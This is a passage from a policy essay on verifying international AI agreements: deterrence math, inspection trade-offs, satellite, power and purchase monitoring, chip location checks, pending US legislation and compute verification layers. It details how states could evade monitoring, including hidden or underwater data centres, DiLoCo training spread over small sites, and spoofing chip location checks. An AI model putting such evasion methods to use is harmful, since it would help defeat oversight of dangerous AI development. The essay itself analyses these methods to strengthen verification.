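Perfect detection fails in this example because the violator expects to escape punishment three times out of four even when caught. With L at 30 and no reward, monitoring can deter the violation only if f is at least one third. A reward works as well as a more credible threat, but only if the state loses it by cheating. If a state that cheats secretly keeps the reward until it is caught and punished, the reward should be counted as part of L.

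There are good reasons to think f is often low. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, quotes Iklé's warning that a violator may hope to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". Roberts adds that as treaties came to include more countries, a breach became more likely to threaten only a few of them. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian states showed little in Iraq's. Governments that would rather not act can also dispute the evidence, particularly when it comes from American intelligence.

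The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington itself is usually "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it wants to protect the process. Krasnoyarsk is a partial counterexample, since the United States called out the breach and got the radar removed, though it never seriously considered leaving the treaty.

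L also depends on the kind of response. Iklé distinguished measures that only restore the position before the treaty from ones that leave the violator worse off. Suppose China secretly trained a banned model and the United States responded by resuming its own training. Both countries would then be competing again, with China ahead, so L would be close to zero.

### Why inspection can be dangerous for the inspected

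The formula makes detection look like something everyone should want more of. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why the inspected state may not. They model two rivals, one of which could secretly build weapons while the other watches. Leaving aside the discount on future payoffs, the state that could arm will keep a deal if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × (W − V) − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects it. S is the total that the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, and therefore the most that the rival can offer as a reward. W is what the cheat could expect from a conflict once it has the new weapons, V is what it gets if the deal collapses, and k is the cost of the programme. The left side is the chance of exposure, through success or discovery, multiplied by the reward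 at stake. The right side is the net gain from cheating. The model in effect sets f at 1, because a detected breach always ends the deal, which is a generous assumption given the evidence on how governments behave.

Inspectors at a military base learn whether the state is cheating, but they also learn how to attack the base. If they learned only whether it was cheating, enough inspection would always make a deal possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. Because they learn both, there is a level of openness beyond which the inspecting side would do better to attack than to keep the agreement. A deal therefore needs enough openness to reassure the inspecting side without leaving the inspected side vulnerable, and sometimes no level of openness does both.

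In Coe and Vaynman's most striking case, Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office in charge of hiding weapons work also guarded Saddam Hussein, and inspectors wanted to search the presidential palaces where he slept. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and this misunderstanding contributed to the 2003 invasion.

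The risk that inspection will expose a country to attack weighs most on weak states with stronger enemies. A country with hundreds of missiles can reveal where some of them are and still strike back, but one with a dozen may lose them all. Weisiger's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes a similar point about nuclear rivals in South Asia and the Middle East, whose relatively small forces make it harder to combine monitoring with security. A strong enemy is also better able to act on what its inspectors find. Closed governments have more secrets to lose, and their armies often run the sites to be inspected. Iran says that inspection has exposed it to attack, and the theory gives a reason to take such complaints seriously, even from a government that may also be cheating.

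In the formula, exposure is a negative B. In the case above where f is 0.6, suppose limited inspections reduce the state's security by 0.5. The total is 10.8 − 0.5 = 10.3, and the state complies. Now suppose inspectors may go anywhere, which raises d to 1 but reduces the state's security by 9. The total is 18 − 9 = 9, and the state refuses. These numbers are also invented, but they show how demanding more thorough inspections can lead a state to refuse when it would have accepted limited ones.

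Engineers can sometimes design inspections that expose fewer of a state's secrets. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles after American negotiators gave up on "anytime, anywhere" inspections. The negotiators instead proposed a sensor at a missile factory that could tell whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

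### Data centres with mixed uses

AI makes this harder because the same chips in the same building can do both civilian and military work. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use and how widely armies and economies use them. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but there are few of them, so inspectors can look closely without seeing much else. Drones and cyber weapons pose the same difficulty and are also widely used. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone", where agreements almost never emerge, and they expect AI to fall into it.

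Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, is somewhat more hopeful about monitoring frontier training, because thousands of chips in one place need power, cooling and network connections that are hard to hide. But the same cluster may also serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. An inspector checking the size of a training run might learn how fast the country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites are used for secret work. Daley has the United States and China in mind. A poorer country would probably be more exposed, since its ministries, banks and security services might all share its only large data centre.

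Daley expects a vicious circle in which fear of spying leads a state to hand over less data, doubt grows, and the other side asks for more access. He proposes "filterability", meaning that the monitoring system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check what inspectors collected and kept. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile government.

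He also points out that detecting a model after it has been trained and copied is too late to serve as a warning. So for AI, d should be the chance of detecting a training run before it ends, which is lower than the chance of ever detecting it. Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting harmful behaviour instead of technology, which would make many of the inspections unnecessary. Governments could then punish an AI-assisted attack without proving what model the attacker had, but only after the damage was done.

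### What the formula leaves out

Chayes and Chayes would object to this formula. They think nobody can put numbers on its quantities, and that a theory of self-interest can explain any decision afterwards by adjusting what the state supposedly wanted. This is a fair criticism of using the formula for prediction, but the formula is still useful for spotting plans that put all their resources into detecting violations and none into responding to them.

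The formula also represents a state as a single actor with one set of interests. Saddam Hussein put his own survival ahead of his country's welfare, and a ruler with those priorities may accept enormous losses for the population rather than a small risk of a coup. Prestige can also discourage or encourage compliance. North Korea displays its chatbot at exhibitions, which suggests that being seen to have AI is part of the gain. When Japan accepted a ban on ivory imports in 1989, the head of its environment agency said he wanted to avoid isolation. Pride was not the only motive, because there had also been hints of American trade sanctions. Simmons, reviewing theories of compliance, notes that scholars who emphasise shared norms do not rule out coercion as a way of spreading them.

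Domestic politics can affect both how severe a treaty's penalties are and whether enemies reach an agreement at all. Downs and colleagues argue that leaders keep the penalties in trade agreements fairly low because they expect to break the rules themselves when a powerful industry demands it. The United States and China might do the same in an AI treaty, and penalties mild enough for them to risk would do little to deter other states. According to New Books Network's summary, *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman's 2026 book argues that the uncertainty created by a change of leader or by social unrest can make arms control between enemies possible.

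## Detecting AI activity without the state's permission

When a state keeps inspectors out, the chance of catching a violation depends on what others can learn from outside. Arms-control treaties use the term "national technical means" for methods that need no permission, such as satellites. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five that could work for AI: satellite and aerial images, energy monitoring, customs data, financial records and whistleblowers. Intelligence agencies can also intercept communications, and anyone can study AI that a state has already deployed. How well most of these methods work depends on the hidden facility's size.

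### Power and size

Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a data centre's power use determines how much cooling it needs. Nvidia rates its standard server with eight H100 chips at 10.2 kilowatts. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that real jobs use about 80% of that, or roughly 1 kilowatt per chip, and that cooling adds another 30 to 110%. So 10,000 H100s need about 10 megawatts for the servers and about 14 megawatts in total with fairly efficient cooling, or 16 with Parshall's preferred cooling figure of 60%. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts 5,000 H100s at about 6 megawatts, which implies 12 for 10,000.

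The sixteen A800s that trained the Jilin-1 image models use about a thousandth as much power as the larger cluster. Nvidia derived the A800 from the A100, and it rates its server with eight A100s at up to 6.5 kilowatts. Two such servers therefore draw at most 13 kilowatts before cooling, slightly more than a typical home charger for an electric car.

The table combines these power estimates with descriptions of cooling equipment from Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*.

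| Cluster | Power with cooling | What shows from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 16 A800s | about 14 kW | nothing unusual |
| 100 H100s | about 140 kW | a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 1,000 H100s | about 1.4 MW | chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 10,000 H100s | about 14 MW | rows of cooling towers or large chillers beside a fairly small building |

### Satellite and thermal images

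Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, if nobody is trying to hide them. A building for 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres, but its cooling equipment makes it stand out. In the United States, just 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. In one test, a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The sample was small, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better.

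Deliberate hiding makes detection much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s can't be ruled out, though the upper end would be difficult to conceal. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) compares three hiding places. An underwater site would be hard to detect once running, but satellites would probably reveal the large marine operation needed to build it. A builder could pass off an underground site as a mine and give it its own power supply. An ordinary industrial building is the easiest option, because deliveries and staff are normal there.

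North Korea has decades of experience with tunnels, but a tunnel does not get rid of heat. Releasing 14 megawatts into a stream that carries one cubic metre of water a second would warm it by about 3°C. The small reactor at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear site, is a useful comparison because it produces roughly 20 to 25 megawatts of heat. According to Daily NK, a Seoul news site that covers North Korea, the reactor building has shown no heat in infrared images since a renovation in summer 2025, probably because workers covered the walls and roof with insulation. But the reactor still discharges warm water, which melts snow and ice along the riverbank. An analyst quoted in RFA's *Satellite imagery reveals increased activity at North Korean nuclear complex* (2026) used this discharge as evidence that the reactor ran from January to April.

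North Korea therefore defeated one kind of sensor but not another. However, analysts already knew where the reactor was. To find an unknown data centre inside a mountain, they would have to notice a patch of warm water somewhere along the country's rivers and coasts.

Iran can also build underground, but it may not need to. It has many ordinary data centres for banks, phone companies and government offices. These centres need cooling too, and a satellite image cannot show whether their servers contain AI chips.

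### Electricity use

AI training usually runs day and night, while most businesses use much less power after closing time, so an electricity company can spot even small clusters. Parshall calculates that sixteen H100s draw about 26 kilowatts with cooling, as much as twenty American homes, and that a company with good data could almost always identify a cluster of that size if the cluster had its own meter.

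Electricity companies have already found hidden loads of this size. By the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year, at sites that Parshall estimates drew 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The local electricity company measured the power entering each part of its network and subtracted what customers' meters recorded. A gap meant theft. Using this method, the company eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

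A cluster can escape this check by drawing power through the meter of a much larger customer, such as a factory, or by generating its own. A bigger problem is that the method needs trustworthy meters, and the governments of North Korea and Iran control their grids. Parshall's results are for a country monitoring itself. Outsiders would have to steal the records, as Wasil and colleagues suggest, or look for new power lines, substations and generators.

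A large cluster's power use is somewhat easier to notice on a small grid. South Korean estimates put North Korea's electricity output at roughly 25 terawatt-hours a year, an average of nearly 3 gigawatts. A 14-megawatt load would be about half a percent of that. Iran generates well over ten times as much electricity, so the same load would be only about 0.03% of its output. In North Korea, a large cluster would take power that other users badly need, and somebody might notice. But half a percent is too little to show up in an outsider's estimate of national output, and the government could connect the cluster directly to a dam. In Iran, unlicensed cryptocurrency miners already run computers around the clock, so an unexplained steady load is less suspicious.

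More efficient chips will make AI clusters harder to detect. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. After five years at that rate, a cluster with the computing power of 10,000 H100s would need about 1.4 megawatts and would no longer stand out in satellite images. A sanctioned state would have to get hold of the new chips first.

### Tracing purchases

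A state has to buy the hardware for a cluster before it can run one, so customs records and bank reports may reveal an unusual flow of chips to a region with no known use for them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) notes that data centres also contain many other specialised components, so suppliers' documents could help expose a hidden site. For example, a large order of chillers and fast network switches would be worth asking about.

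Large purchases are also harder to hide. At the prices used in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), 10,000 H100s with their servers and networking cost about $500 million. Sixteen A100s cost about $230,000, which would hardly stand out in a trading company's accounts.

Records of who owns AI chips have large gaps. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further work would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for, and a cluster of 10,000 chips would be 1% of those.

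Smugglers also falsify the records. The US Justice Department alleges that a businessman and his company misdescribed shipments of advanced chips and received more than $50 million in transfers from China. The payments were traceable, but according to the indictment the chips still reached China and other destinations.

North Korea has so little legal trade in advanced electronics that any AI chip sent there is suspicious. But these shipments are hard to detect, because goods smuggled across the Chinese border don't appear in customs records. Daily NK's *North Korea smuggles high-end computers and GPUs from China* (2026) describes large recent imports of electronics. However, GPUs, the type of chip used for most AI, include both gaming cards and data-centre chips, and the difference matters a great deal for training AI. Iranian companies, by contrast, regularly buy ordinary servers, so a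 few servers with AI chips are easier to hide among them.

### Insiders and intercepted communications

A technician can reveal a cluster of any size, including one that no satellite would find. Wasil and colleagues recommend offering whistleblowers rewards, legal protection and secure ways to make contact. They cite an American programme for reporting financial crime that paid $83 million to three people who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money. Rahman expects whistleblower programmes to work well against private evaders but poorly against states, which can keep a project small and punish people who talk.

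Inside sources are especially scarce in North Korea. Only about 230 North Koreans reached South Korea in 2024, compared with more than 2,900 in 2009, and few defectors have worked on secret technical projects. People outside the country may be more useful sources, since a broker, shipping clerk or banker may handle a purchase before it crosses the border. Iran is less closed. Its engineers travel and emigrate, and its reported satellite deal came to light through a leak.

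Intercepted messages and hacked computers can also expose a project of any size. They could reveal which model a state is training and how long the run will last, which photographs can't show. A careful state can keep its training computers off the internet and send sensitive messages by hand. Harrison Dupré notes that most North Koreans can use only a domestic network cut off from the global internet. This gives foreign hackers fewer ways in. Iran's companies and universities are better connected, so they are more exposed.

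Nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows how well intercepting communications works for detecting AI activity. Even a good interception may be hard to use, because publishing it could show the target how the agency got it. If the agency withholds it, other governments would have to take the accusation on trust, and many would not.

### Traces of AI in use

A state's use of AI can also leave evidence, as North Korea's chatbot and the hackers' ChatGPT accounts did. Even a system running on a single chip can leave such evidence, but only after someone deploys it, and a state that keeps a model to itself leaves much less.

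Anyone can download a good model, so a fluent Korean or Persian chatbot is not evidence of a secret training run. A system clearly better than any published model would suggest secret training, stolen weights, or use of a foreign company's model through a false account. North Korea mostly shows what it wants others to see. Iranian researchers publish more, so outsiders can follow civilian work more easily but still learn little about military projects.

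### Training spread over many small sites

All the methods that depend on size become weaker if a developer splits a training run across many sites. Developers normally keep thousands of chips together because the chips have to exchange updates after every step. A newer method called DiLoCo needs far less communication. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, then the sites exchange compressed summaries of their changes, average them and continue.

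Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, built a simulator to test whether someone could use this method to get around the 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft treaty. He assumed home-quality internet connections of 100 megabits a second and a time limit of about two years.

| Training run | Sites needed | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP, the level the draft would ban | 2 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million |
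| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, as for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B | 625 | $441 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion |

The draft already prohibited this, because it treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that anyone who discovered one site would find a permitted number of chips, and the owner could deny that they were part of a larger cluster.

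Rahman also found a loophole in the draft, which measured clusters only by processing speed. Each site in a DiLoCo run also needs enough memory to hold a copy of the model. Fifty A100s are slightly slower than sixteen H100s but have 4,000 gigabytes of memory, more than three times as much. He therefore proposed also monitoring any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of sixteen H100s. The largest model that fits on one unmonitored site would shrink from 240 billion to about 91 billion parameters. An evader would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost roughly 50% more, although MIRI's earlier summary says the cost "nearly doubles".

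Sixteen A800s with 80 gigabytes of memory each have exactly 1,280 gigabytes in total. The rule covers only clusters above that figure, so these would not be monitored, but adding a seventeenth chip would put the cluster over the limit. Under the old definition, the owner could have had about fifty chips without being monitored.

The new memory limit does not stop the cheapest violation, Rahman's two-site run, because the sixteen H100s at each site are exactly at that limit too.

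MIRI thinks it "highly unlikely" that an evader could keep a distributed run secret, but gives no probability. It argues that technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites and one of them would reveal the run. This is persuasive for a huge network, but a handful of people could look after two sites. Rahman is more cautious about detecting evasion by states. He rates chip registries, the memory limit and short-notice inspections as moderately effective against them, and monitoring of internet traffic as almost useless, because the traffic is encrypted and no heavier than a household's.

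Parshall does give numbers, though they are for the United States and depend on visits. With faster connections and no memory limit, he estimates that a run of 10^26 FLOP would need 131 sites with sixteen H100s each. About 235,000 American businesses use enough electricity to hide one. The chance that *n* random visits find at least one site is

1 − (1 − 131/235,000)^*n*,

which reaches 95% at about 5,300 visits, or 2,650 a year for two years. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need only 13 sites, and finding one would take about 24,000 visits a year. In a country that allows no visits, *n* is zero.

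All these figures are uncertain. The largest DiLoCo-based run that Rahman cites used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the level that MIRI would ban, so the simulator extrapolates well beyond what anyone has done. But Kryś, Sharma and Egan, like MIRI, warn that spreading out training makes it harder to detect.

For North Korea or Iran, a secret training run on two small sites would make little sense today, because after two years it would produce a model trained with about a quarter of the compute used for DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download. A more ambitious government could use larger sites. If it divided 10,000 H100s among ten military bases, each site would draw about 1.4 megawatts, and satellites would probably miss them all. Scher and Thiergart think a state with 5,000 chips could probably hide them even in one place, so they recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than searching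 for buildings.

### Why suspicions are hard to settle

Even a good sensor produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose a country has 1,000 sites that could hold a cluster and 2 of them are illicit. A sensor flags 90% of illicit sites and 2% of innocent ones. On average it flags

2 × 0.90 = 1.8 illicit sites and 998 × 0.02 ≈ 20 innocent ones.

Only about 1 flagged site in 12 is real.

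A second sensor of the same quality would help a lot if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. About 1.6 illicit sites and 0.4 innocent ones would then set off both, so four in five of the remaining suspicions would be correct. But mistakes are often related. A refrigerated warehouse and a cryptocurrency mine both use power steadily and give off a lot of heat, so either could set off false alarms on both a thermal camera and an electricity monitor.

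Inspectors could settle the matter by visiting all 22 flagged sites, but without visits analysts can only collect more of the same evidence. Epoch AI works mostly on large sites that nobody is hiding, and TechSpot reports that its estimates of a data centre's capacity from visible cooling equipment can still be off by a factor of two. In a statement quoted by 404 Media, Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who uses it.

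A new building at Yongbyon shows how long such doubts can last. Researchers at CSIS, an American think tank, examined a satellite picture from April 2026 and considered whether the building was for enriching uranium. But they could not explain why North Korea would put an enrichment plant about two kilometres from its existing ones. Analysts have studied Yongbyon for decades and know what nuclear equipment looks like. They would have less evidence to help them identify a warehouse that might contain servers.

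An accused government can refuse an inspection, but refusal does not prove guilt, because even an innocent state may fear what inspectors would learn. The odds that a flagged site is illicit also differ between countries. North Korea probably has fewer buildings with enough power for a cluster, but it is better at hiding them. If it had 100 candidate sites, 2 of them illicit, and the sensor detected only half of the illicit ones, about 1 flag in 3 would be correct, but one illicit site would typically go undetected. Iran has many ordinary data centres, so it is closer to the first example. A 1-in-12 chance that a flagged site there is illicit might justify asking questions or checking a supplier's records, but bombing every flagged site would hit about twenty innocent ones.

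## Inspections and checks built into chips

Inspectors inside the suspicious buildings would soon know which ones held AI chips, but they would need the government's permission to enter. Harack, Trager and colleagues call this cooperative verification in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report led from Oxford University. The state under scrutiny takes part, for example by opening its sites or letting others attach equipment to its computers. Satellites and spies can show roughly how much computing power a country is building, but Harack and colleagues think these methods cannot reliably show what the computers are doing.

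Their report makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that training will work well when spread over many small sites and that armies will use the same chips for secret work. They still expect that, after a few years of serious effort, states could check whether data centres follow the rules.

| Type of agreement | Could states verify it in 2025? | After five years of serious work? |
|---|---|---|
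| Pooling resources for a shared project | yes | yes |
| Sharing chips or knowledge of AI risks | yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | the same |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | no | maybe |
| Rules on what data centres compute | no | yes |
| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | very limited | limited |

Every "yes" depends on governments that want to show they are complying.

### From the factory to the data centre

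Advanced chips are easiest to track when they are made, because so few factories produce them. The manufacturer could give each chip an identity that is hard to change and enter it in a registry. Every later owner would report where the chip is and who they sell it to. But a reseller who sends chips to Pyongyang will not report the sale, so someone has to check whether the chips are where the registry lists them.

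*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often it changes hands. That body could be the chip's designer, a trusted third party, or the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls.

The simplest check is to visit a data centre and count its chips. A smuggler can defeat a count by putting dummies or broken chips in the empty slots, so inspectors also need to test some of the chips. Suppose a data centre declares 10,000 chips and 100 of them are fakes. Testing about 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. If only 16 are fakes, inspectors have to test about 1,700 for the same chance.

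The timing of visits matters as much as the number of tests. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can borrow chips to replace missing ones, or remove equipment that should not be there. Between visits, cameras and seals can help inspectors track hardware entering and leaving the site. A camera can show a server leaving the building but not what the server was computing. If the government switches the cameras off, inspectors may never reconstruct what they missed.

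### Measuring how far away a chip is

A company or government can also check a chip's location remotely, by timing a message:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer stores a secret key in the chip and keeps a matching public key, which can check the chip's signatures but cannot produce them.
2. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
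4. The server checks the signature and records how long the reply took.

Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The signature shows that the reply came from something that holds that chip's key. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so

maximum distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2.

A round trip of 10 ms therefore puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the server. The real distance is usually much shorter, because cables take detours and equipment adds delay. The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer, because forwarding messages to a distant chip takes extra time. The 1,000 km limit assumes the signal travels through fibre. Radio travels through air at about 300 km per ms, so a chip connected by a private chain of microwave links could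 be up to 1,500 km away.

Locating a chip to within 1,000 km is not precise enough for North Korea and Iran. If a cloud company declares that its chips are in Dubai, a 10 ms reply to a server in that city would rule out Tehran, about 1,200 km away, but not the Iranian city of Shiraz, which is less than half as far. To rule out the whole Iranian mainland, which is roughly 150 km away at its closest, the reply would have to arrive within about 1.5 ms. To rule out Pyongyang, about 195 km from Seoul, a chip declared to be in South Korea would have to answer a server in Seoul in just under 2 ms. A data centre in the same city as the server could probably reply fast enough in both cases. But timing would be useless in Dandong, a Chinese city on the North Korean border, because a chip taken across the river would answer only microseconds later.

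A smuggler would probably keep the chip off the internet, so the server would get no reply. That would be suspicious but ambiguous, because chips also break, sit in warehouses or lose their connection. If 1% of 100,000 chips failed to reply at any time for such ordinary reasons, sixteen smuggled chips would be hidden among about 1,000 others. A more skilled smuggler might extract the chip's secret key and put it in a small device near the server, so that the device could reply in place of the missing chip.

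CSET compared several ways of checking chips' locations, including inspections by video and inventory software. It found timed messages the most robust of the methods that could be repeated cheaply across many chips, and wants physical inspections to follow up the leads they produce. It calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and expects the checks to make smuggling more expensive, but warns that their shortcomings have received too little attention.

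### The American bills and Nvidia's requirement

The United States is close to making some kind of location check compulsory for exported AI chips. As introduced, the Senate version of the Chip Security Act would have required location verification within 180 days. The House version passed in committee by 42 votes to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). In early December 2026, Senator Tim Scott cleared the measure to be added to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). On 9 December the measure was in the House's final version of the defence bill, and The Business Times expected Congress to pass the bill within days (*New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

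In June, Huizenga (2026) offered a weaker version of the bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which gives the Commerce Department a year to require "chip security mechanisms" on exports. Instead of timed messages, the department could accept periodic audits or statements from a reliable company that it still has all its chips. A registry of chips and their users is optional. The department may also waive the requirements if they put too great a burden on American competitiveness and enough foreign chips are available without such checks.

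In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal background, objects to similar wording in the committee's version. "Periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so the owner may have time to prepare. Rehman calculates that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the act passes, because the government has two years to assess them and two more to require them. Rehman also considers the optional registry a missed opportunity, since its records could later help to verify a treaty. These criticisms are sensible, and the one about the registry matters most for any future international rule.

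Huizenga's text does not require the department to impose checks on chips that were not designed or marketed for AI data centres. Gaming cards, which North Korea reportedly imports, would therefore probably not be covered.

Chip companies have fought the bill. In March 2026 their trade association called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Nothing was in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account.

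Nvidia has since adopted part of the idea. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* explains. It covers just over 100,000 chips, about half a percent of the 20 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide. The requirement would not apply to brokers who buy and resell servers, because they are not cloud providers, though Nvidia says it will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

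Nvidia opposes features that could disable a chip. After some American politicians suggested "kill switches" for exported chips in 2025, the company replied that there was "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). It worried that hackers would find and use the same backdoor. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object, because China's internet regulator had summoned it days earlier over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip. Huizenga's version does not direct the government to require kill switches, or even physical changes to the hardware for location checks.

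Location checks are less dangerous than kill switches because they only report where a chip is. They still raise privacy problems, since data from a server can reveal how heavily a customer uses it, and some countries restrict sending such data abroad. Huizenga's version requires the Commerce Department to allow for those laws. Smugglers who have a chip in their own workshop can spend months trying to defeat its location check, and the bill also orders a study of how much it would cost to do this on a large scale.

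### Checking what the chips compute

A chip's location does not show whether it is training a banned model or answering customers' questions. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND and elsewhere, inspectors must check both that a state did the work it declared and that it did no other large-scale work. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of verification, so that if a state defeats one, another may still detect the cheating.

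| Layer | How it works | Readiness | Against a state that refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip logs traces of its own work for confidential analysis | Some versions are common, but hard security problems remain | Of little use without access to the logs |
| Network taps | A device copies data passing between chips and compares it with the declared work | Needs new designs and testing | No use |
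| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices help estimate the total work done | Needs research and new equipment | No use |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely | Ready | Works if someone can get a message out |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Largely ready | No use inside the country |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, hacking and interception | In use | Still works, with uncertain results |

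The three layers that rely on people need little preparation, but how well they work depends on whether staff are willing to talk or unable to lie. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating part of it. During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Inspectors could pick one at random, run the next stretch of training with the declared data and code, and see whether they arrive at the next checkpoint. They would need a small computer cluster that both sides trust, because otherwise the inspectors might steal the model or the developer might fake the result. AI chips also give slightly different answers when they repeat the same calculation, so the comparison has to allow small differences. A cheating developer might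 design data and code to exploit that allowance, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such tricks as an open problem.

Even a perfect rerun only confirms work that the developer declared. To find hidden work, inspectors would compare the declared total with what the whole data centre could have done, using its power consumption as a guide. This takes great precision. If 10,000 H100s run at half their maximum speed, they perform

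10^4 × 5 × 10^14 × 2.6 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP a month.

A run of 10^24 FLOP, the level MIRI's draft treaty would ban, is about 8% of that. Spread over a year, it is only 0.6% of the total. An owner could hide it by claiming that the declared work ran slightly less efficiently than it did, since the efficiency of real training jobs varies by far more than 0.6%. Much larger runs would be harder to hide. Baker and colleagues intend their six layers for those runs, which use thousands of chips for several months, so the layers would not cover work as small as the Jilin-1 models, which used sixteen chips.

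Harack and colleagues propose a more ambitious plan that also covers small data centres, because they assume that small sites can train large models together. Each data centre would have special monitoring hardware, and computers in a separate data centre that all sides have inspected and trust would analyse the evidence without showing it to anyone. They think this could be working "within a few years", which seems possible for the technology but is optimistic for getting rival governments to install each other's equipment.

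Distrust of the chips is another obstacle. China or Iran would have good reason to wonder what else an American security feature did, and the United States would have the same worry about a Chinese one. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning a sample of chips and comparing the scans with the published design, but nobody can yet do this reliably. External taps and sensors avoid part of the problem, because both sides can inspect them before installing them. Engineers could also add some versions to existing chips.

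### When the state refuses everything

Inspections, cameras, taps and sensors are useless in a country that refuses to allow them. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could make refusal itself a violation, and that the other parties could presume the state was hiding something worse. This would work only against a state that had joined the treaty. The presumption can also be wrong, as it was about Iraq before the 2003 invasion.

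Chip checks have some effect because they constrain sellers and resellers before the hardware reaches the refusing state. Suppose a broker in a third country buys 200 chips, and a month later all of them stop responding to the checks. The manufacturer can demand an inspection and refuse to sell the broker any more. A state that needs 10,000 chips would have to find fifty such brokers, or brokers willing to risk much larger orders. But a state that needs only sixteen chips can get them in one delivery, and punishing the broker afterward would not recover them.

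An expiring licence is the only chip-based method that could have any effect after that. The manufacturer would build the chip to slow down or stop unless it regularly received a new signed code, so a smuggled chip would become useless when its code ran out. Whoever issued the codes would also have power over every honest customer, including hospitals and foreign governments. Baker and colleagues advise requiring several parties to approve any such use of a verification system. No American bill described here would require expiring licences, and Nvidia's objection to kill switches also applies to them.

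These measures would not affect chips that are already out of reach. Baker and colleagues think that insecure chips may have to be replaced if states want to rely on built-in features, and a state that refuses inspections would be unlikely to hand over its old ones. An American system would also not cover Chinese-made chips, so China would have to set up its own. Chips wear out and become outdated, so controls on new ones would matter more each year, unless smaller and older clusters were still enough for what the state wanted to do.

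### Why AI weapons are harder still

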